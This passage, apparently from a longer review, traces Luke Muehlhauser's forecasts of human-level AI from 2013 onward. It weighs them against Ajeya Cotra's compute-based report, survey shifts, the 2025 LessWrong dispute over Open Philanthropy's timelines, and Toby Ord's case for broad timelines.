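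Muehlhauser guessed that he might have believed the hype himself if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thought his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. One reason was a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser had expected it to be poor, but he found Dreyfus largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. If so, a careful outsider could have seen that the early optimism was badly founded. But he acknowledged that he could not know how he would have judged the report without fifty years of hindsight.

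He acknowledged that the study was also incomplete and unsystematic, and that it concentrated on the earliest years. He had not had time to read Margaret Boden's 2006 history of the field, perhaps the most substantial one he missed. He had found several forecasts missing from the dataset and suspected there were many more. He also said he could not easily summarise all the evidence behind his impressions, and hoped others would read the same sources and see whether they agreed.

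### Forecasts of ten years or more

A record of good long-range forecasts on other subjects would give some reason to trust forecasts of HLMI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such a record in studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He considered scoring some old forecasts himself, but decided the results wouldn't justify the effort. He also paid the researchers behind one unusually transparent study to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts. He found it difficult to learn much from any of this.

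Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

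Forecasters had also rarely given probabilities, so researchers could not check whether the forecasters' confidence was justified. Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions were, since anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. To adjust for difficulty, researchers need to know how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions, and they usually could not find out.

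Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody had a definite plan to check their answers. When one method did better than another, researchers could seldom tell why, because very few had run experiments that could separate the causes. It was also unclear how far any result would apply to Open Philanthropy, whose staff had different training and made different kinds of forecasts, often in a hurry.

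The research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoids most of these problems, but it provided little evidence about long-range forecasts. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. In an earlier project he had asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" scores were mostly for forecasts of three to five years. People sometimes cite those scores as evidence that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines toward chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. In 2023 he added a note that Tetlock and colleagues had since published more evidence on the longer forecasts.

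Muehlhauser could not tell from his study how much to discount long-range forecasts, or whether to discount them at all, so the study does not prove that long-range forecasting fails. If researchers had scored a thousand such forecasts and found that events given an 80% chance happened only 40% of the time, readers would have reason to trust the next 80% forecast much less. Muehlhauser had no such result. He planned for Open Philanthropy to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities attached, so that it might eventually learn how good its own were.

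### How his position had shifted

In 2013, Muehlhauser gave reasons to expect experts to be bad at forecasting AI, mainly biased samples and the lack of feedback. By 2019 he was making the weaker claim that nobody had the data to tell how good long-range forecasts were in general. He did not withdraw the earlier argument, and the two are compatible, since there can be reasons to expect experts to forecast badly even if nobody has measured their accuracy.

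By 2019 he had also become less sure which forecasting methods work. In 2015 he had cited a 2012 report by Carie Mullins for the claim that extending numerical trends usually beats expert judgement, and had called the report the most exhaustive study of past technology forecasts he had seen. In the 2019 article he listed the study based on the same data among those with many of the problems above, and wrote that he did not find its benchmark for random guessing convincing. As in 2013, he favoured precise questions and numerical probabilities, but he said he had been unable to learn much about which practices make forecasts more accurate ten or more years ahead.

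## What has Muehlhauser said since 2020, and how have the earlier estimates held up?

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, published in July 2021, Muehlhauser advised people who wanted to influence how governments and companies handle transformative AI. He suggested preparing for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which the decisions that matter most might be made. If a crunch time comes before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. The 2025 to 2060 range is for the start of a crunch time, so it isn't an updated estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

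### What the window means

We can't get a median date from this, because Muehlhauser did not say how likely he thinks a crunch time before 2100 is, or how much probability he meant by "most likely." To use invented numbers, someone might think there is a 70% chance of a crunch time before 2100 and, if there is one, a 60% chance that it starts between 2025 and 2060. That person would put the overall chance of a start in those years at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which is less than half.

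The window also concerns when decisions are made, and the technology might arrive at a different time. If transformative AI arrived exactly when a crunch time ended, the extremes of his guess would put its arrival between 2027 and 2075. But he did not say when in a crunch time it would arrive, and he noted that many of the most important decisions might be made even earlier.

He expected policymakers in the US, China and a few other places to make the key decisions, along with technology firms with very large computing resources and perhaps a few semiconductor firms. He wrote of all these guesses, "I won't argue for these guesses here." A rough window may be enough for career advice, because building credibility in government takes years whatever the date. But the window is weak evidence about when AI will arrive, since readers cannot check his reasoning. In the same post he still doubted,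 as he had in his 2019 study, that anyone can do long-range forecasting successfully.

### New evidence from computing

In a footnote, Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. Much of it is about computing, including OpenAI's *AI and Compute* and *AI and Efficiency*, its papers on scaling laws, and a draft report on timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he had been inclined to place very little weight on hardware extrapolation, so he seems to have changed his view, though the newer research is also a different kind of evidence.

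The older method estimates when a machine as fast as a brain will become cheap to run, but doesn't address where the software would come from. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, measured as the number of operations a computer performs while the model learns. In deep learning, training produces much of what a programmer once had to write, so her question covers part of the software problem. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. Transformative AI becomes feasible when developers can afford the required amount.

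Researchers had also begun to measure what Muehlhauser could not in 2016. Scaling laws, for example, describe how a model's errors fall as developers add computation and data. Cotra's report (quoted at length in a LessWrong comment on Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*) also relies on an experiment by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of the 2012 model, and the 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation. The experiment separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better chips, which Muehlhauser had not seen how to do.

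Cotra still had to estimate how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six alternatives:

| Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| A human's learning from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| A brain-sized network, quick feedback on each task | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| A network sized by the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
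| A brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| A brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the brain estimates Grace used in 2015. The halving times also involve judgement. Hernandez and Brown measured about 16 months for image classifiers, but Cotra assumed slower progress. Her method uses better measurements than the old one, but the answer still depends heavily on which comparison with nature the forecaster trusts.

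Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Muehlhauser found her report informative but did not say he accepted this date. His list also includes work not based on computing, such as an Open Philanthropy report that estimates the chance of human-level AI largely from how long researchers have been trying.

### Later statements without dates

Muehlhauser has written about AI policy and grantmaking several times since 2020 without giving a timeline. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he referred only to advanced AI that people would put to use "in the coming decades". As an example of how far transformative AI can differ from HLMI, he wrote that a few narrow systems that automated parts of American and Russian nuclear command would count as transformative if they were the main cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war.

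In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Muehlhauser weakly expected policies such as subsidies for American chip factories to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably shorten AI timelines. He had weakly favoured such policies a year earlier. He thought slowing AI in 2023 was less important than creating the ability to slow it later, during the most dangerous period. He said his opinions assumed a strategic picture similar to Karnofsky's, but that doesn't establish that he shared Karnofsky's dates.

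In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as lukeprog, Muehlhauser wrote that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He was more agnostic once he took into account other people's opinions and comparable cases. This view concerns what would happen if someone built superintelligence, not when he expected it. His forum comments from 2026 are about hiring and grants.

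The crunch-time window therefore seems to be his latest published figure about timing, though he may have given others in talks or interviews.

### The ten-year prediction

Muehlhauser's confident prediction that HLMI would not arrive within ten years proved correct when the period ended in October 2025. At that point no machine, at any price, could do 95% of listed occupations, many of them manual, as well as the median paid worker. The small number of jobs that AI had taken over is not enough by itself to show this, because under his test a machine can cost 10,000 times as much as a person.

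Counting from the last revision of his report, the prediction ran to July 2026 and still held. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded that month, treats the gap between "clean" and "messy" work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting. Researchers were studying it by letting AI managers run a real café and shop, where the AIs had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Software engineering is only a small part of the work in 95% of occupations, and even for software, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid 2028 as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

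The margin was smaller for some work on a computer. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at certain software tasks that take a person years. These tasks need few new ideas and their results are cheap and easy to check, so they leave out much of what a software developer does. Still, if Muehlhauser's definition had left out manual jobs, an equally confident prediction for twelve or thirteen years would look much riskier than his ten-year one.

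His success is also weak evidence of his skill. He gave no probability, so his prediction would have counted as correct whether he was 60% or 99% sure. The most-cited AI scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2024 as their median year for a 10% chance of HLMI, so someone who copied their answers would have made much the same prediction.

The report's remark about PlayStation 3 games was only an example of how a forecaster might set a lower bound, so it should not count as a further prediction. The 15-year period in that example would not end until 2030 anyway.

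### The 2015 interval and the 2013 bound

The interval of 10 to 120 years runs to 2135, and nobody can score it until HLMI arrives or that date passes. But someone who has learned nothing else about AI since 2015 should now expect HLMI later than they did then, because the first ten years have passed without it. If Muehlhauser had left 15% on each side of the interval, the 15% for those ten years is now gone, and the chance that the true date falls within the interval rises from 70% to 70/85, or about 82%. On the equal-tailed lognormal curve used earlier as an illustration, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2060.

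Much of the other evidence favours earlier dates. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post compared forecasts of what the largest training runs would cost. In 2022, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, expected $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's report had already predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025. The commenter concluded that the wider world had massively underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts of his own, added that progress on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had surprised basically everyone, though the better forecasters adjusted quickly. These forecasts were of spending and test scores, so they cannot show that a given date for HLMI is too late, but they are evidence against the old assumption that forecasts of AI are usually too optimistic.

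In 2013, Muehlhauser distrusted surveys partly because they reached too many optimists, which suggests moving their dates later. Since then, researchers' own dates have moved earlier. Their expected waiting times shortened by about 30% between the large surveys of 2022 and 2023, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. This is awkward for Muehlhauser's argument, because the optimists may have been closer to the truth even if they were overrepresented.

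The 2013 bound was a claim about how confident anyone should be given the evidence at the time, so later events can't strictly refute it, but they can show whether it would still be sensible. Ord reads Kokotajlo's current forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, for a total of 76% by January 2037. Muehlhauser's bound, read at the 70% level, would have ruled out being that confident in a date before 2043. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which demands more skill than HLMI but no manual work.

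Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016 and now head of Anthropic, has been more confident still. Ord quotes him as saying in early 2025 that AI would be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. This milestone also differs from HLMI, so his dates aren't directly comparable with Muehlhauser's interval. Still, forecasters who are confident of major milestones well before 2043 now have evidence that nobody had in 2013, and the early side of the bound no longer looks like a good rule for all of them.

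### Did Open Philanthropy expect AI too late?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement of holding bad AI timelines, letting them control funding, and promoting them over saner views. His main example was Cotra's report, whose median estimate in 2020 was still 30 years away. He was not impressed that the organisation had also acknowledged a 10% chance by 2036. He compared this to a ship that has hit an iceberg, where one person shouts for everyone to get into the lifeboats while an expert in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that it sinks within a week.

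In the LessWrong discussion, a former CHAI researcher whom Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020, which gives the first part of the charge some support. Commenters disagreed much more about whether that view controlled how the organisation spent its money.

One comment came from the person who oversaw the organisation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. This was evidently Karnofsky, since the writer quotes Karnofsky's published estimates as his own. He now gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier estimates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he argued that a person can make good decisions with a mediocre forecast. In his view, a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, and he had spent a lot of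 time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years were left. Another commenter thought most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the published medians suggested, because staff believed they could do more good there.

Another question is whether Open Philanthropy held back shorter estimates. Tom Davidson's later report for the organisation, on takeoff speeds, corrected a fault in Cotra's model by including the help that AI gives to AI research, which shortens timelines. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, which might suggest that Open Philanthropy waited until short timelines were respectable. An engineer who had worked on it replied that the basic model and argument already existed in December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year improving and checking them. This seems to answer the charge of suppression well, though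 most of the other replies rely on the memories of people who were involved.

Others defended the forecasts. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's standard for transformative AI was very high, enough to raise the world economy's growth to 20–30% a year. By that standard he still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable, and his own was 2045. Ord defended the Oxford researchers by giving the results of a 2017 exercise he had run with eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, far earlier than Yudkowsky had said they expected.

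The organisation has since described its record more favourably. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the 2016 estimate had felt very bold and now looked "accurate or even conservative". On its *Navigating Transformative AI* page, Coefficient Giving also asks for projects that would be particularly useful if timelines are short.

We can't infer Muehlhauser's own median from any of this. He led one part of the grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy says in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that its staff don't share a single view. When a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own hints implied a date around 2028 to 2030, Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. Muehlhauser's 2015 report was closer to that advice than to Cotra's method in one respect, since he opened it by saying that we know very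 little.

### Is a wide range still reasonable?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should spread their probability over many years instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. The experts' own ranges are also wide. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

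Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126, and his median is 2038, only 12 years away. Muehlhauser's 70% interval is for a different milestone, HLMI, but ends at a similar date, 2135. Ord's forecast shows that a very long interval can have quite an early median, which is another reason not to read Muehlhauser's interval as a prediction that HLMI was far off.

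The argument from disagreement is weaker if some experts deserve more trust than others, as the forecasts of training costs suggest. A forecaster who gives superforecasters and AI specialists equal weight may well end up with dates that are too late. This is a reason to move the middle of the range earlier, but much less of a reason to narrow the range, because the specialists disagree among themselves and some have changed their minds a lot. For example, the person at Redwood Research who wrote the post on software tasks nearly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and called these guesses unstable.

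Some readers accepted the wide range but disagreed with Ord's conclusion. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. He concludes that people should do more slow work of this kind. These readers argue that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests, because they are more dangerous, fewer people are working on them now, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present. Ord agrees that most governments and academics should prepare more for early AI, and rejects the objection mainly for people who already work on AI risk.

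Another reader complained that Ord's milestone is vague. Ord describes transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress, and these could happen years apart. Ord replied that a precise milestone can miss what matters. A forecast for AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs depends on the hardest 1%, which might be jobs reserved for humans for legal reasons. Muehlhauser's definition partly avoids this problem because it requires only 95% of occupations, but anyone who uses it to plan still has to guess how long before or after HLMI the largest changes would come.
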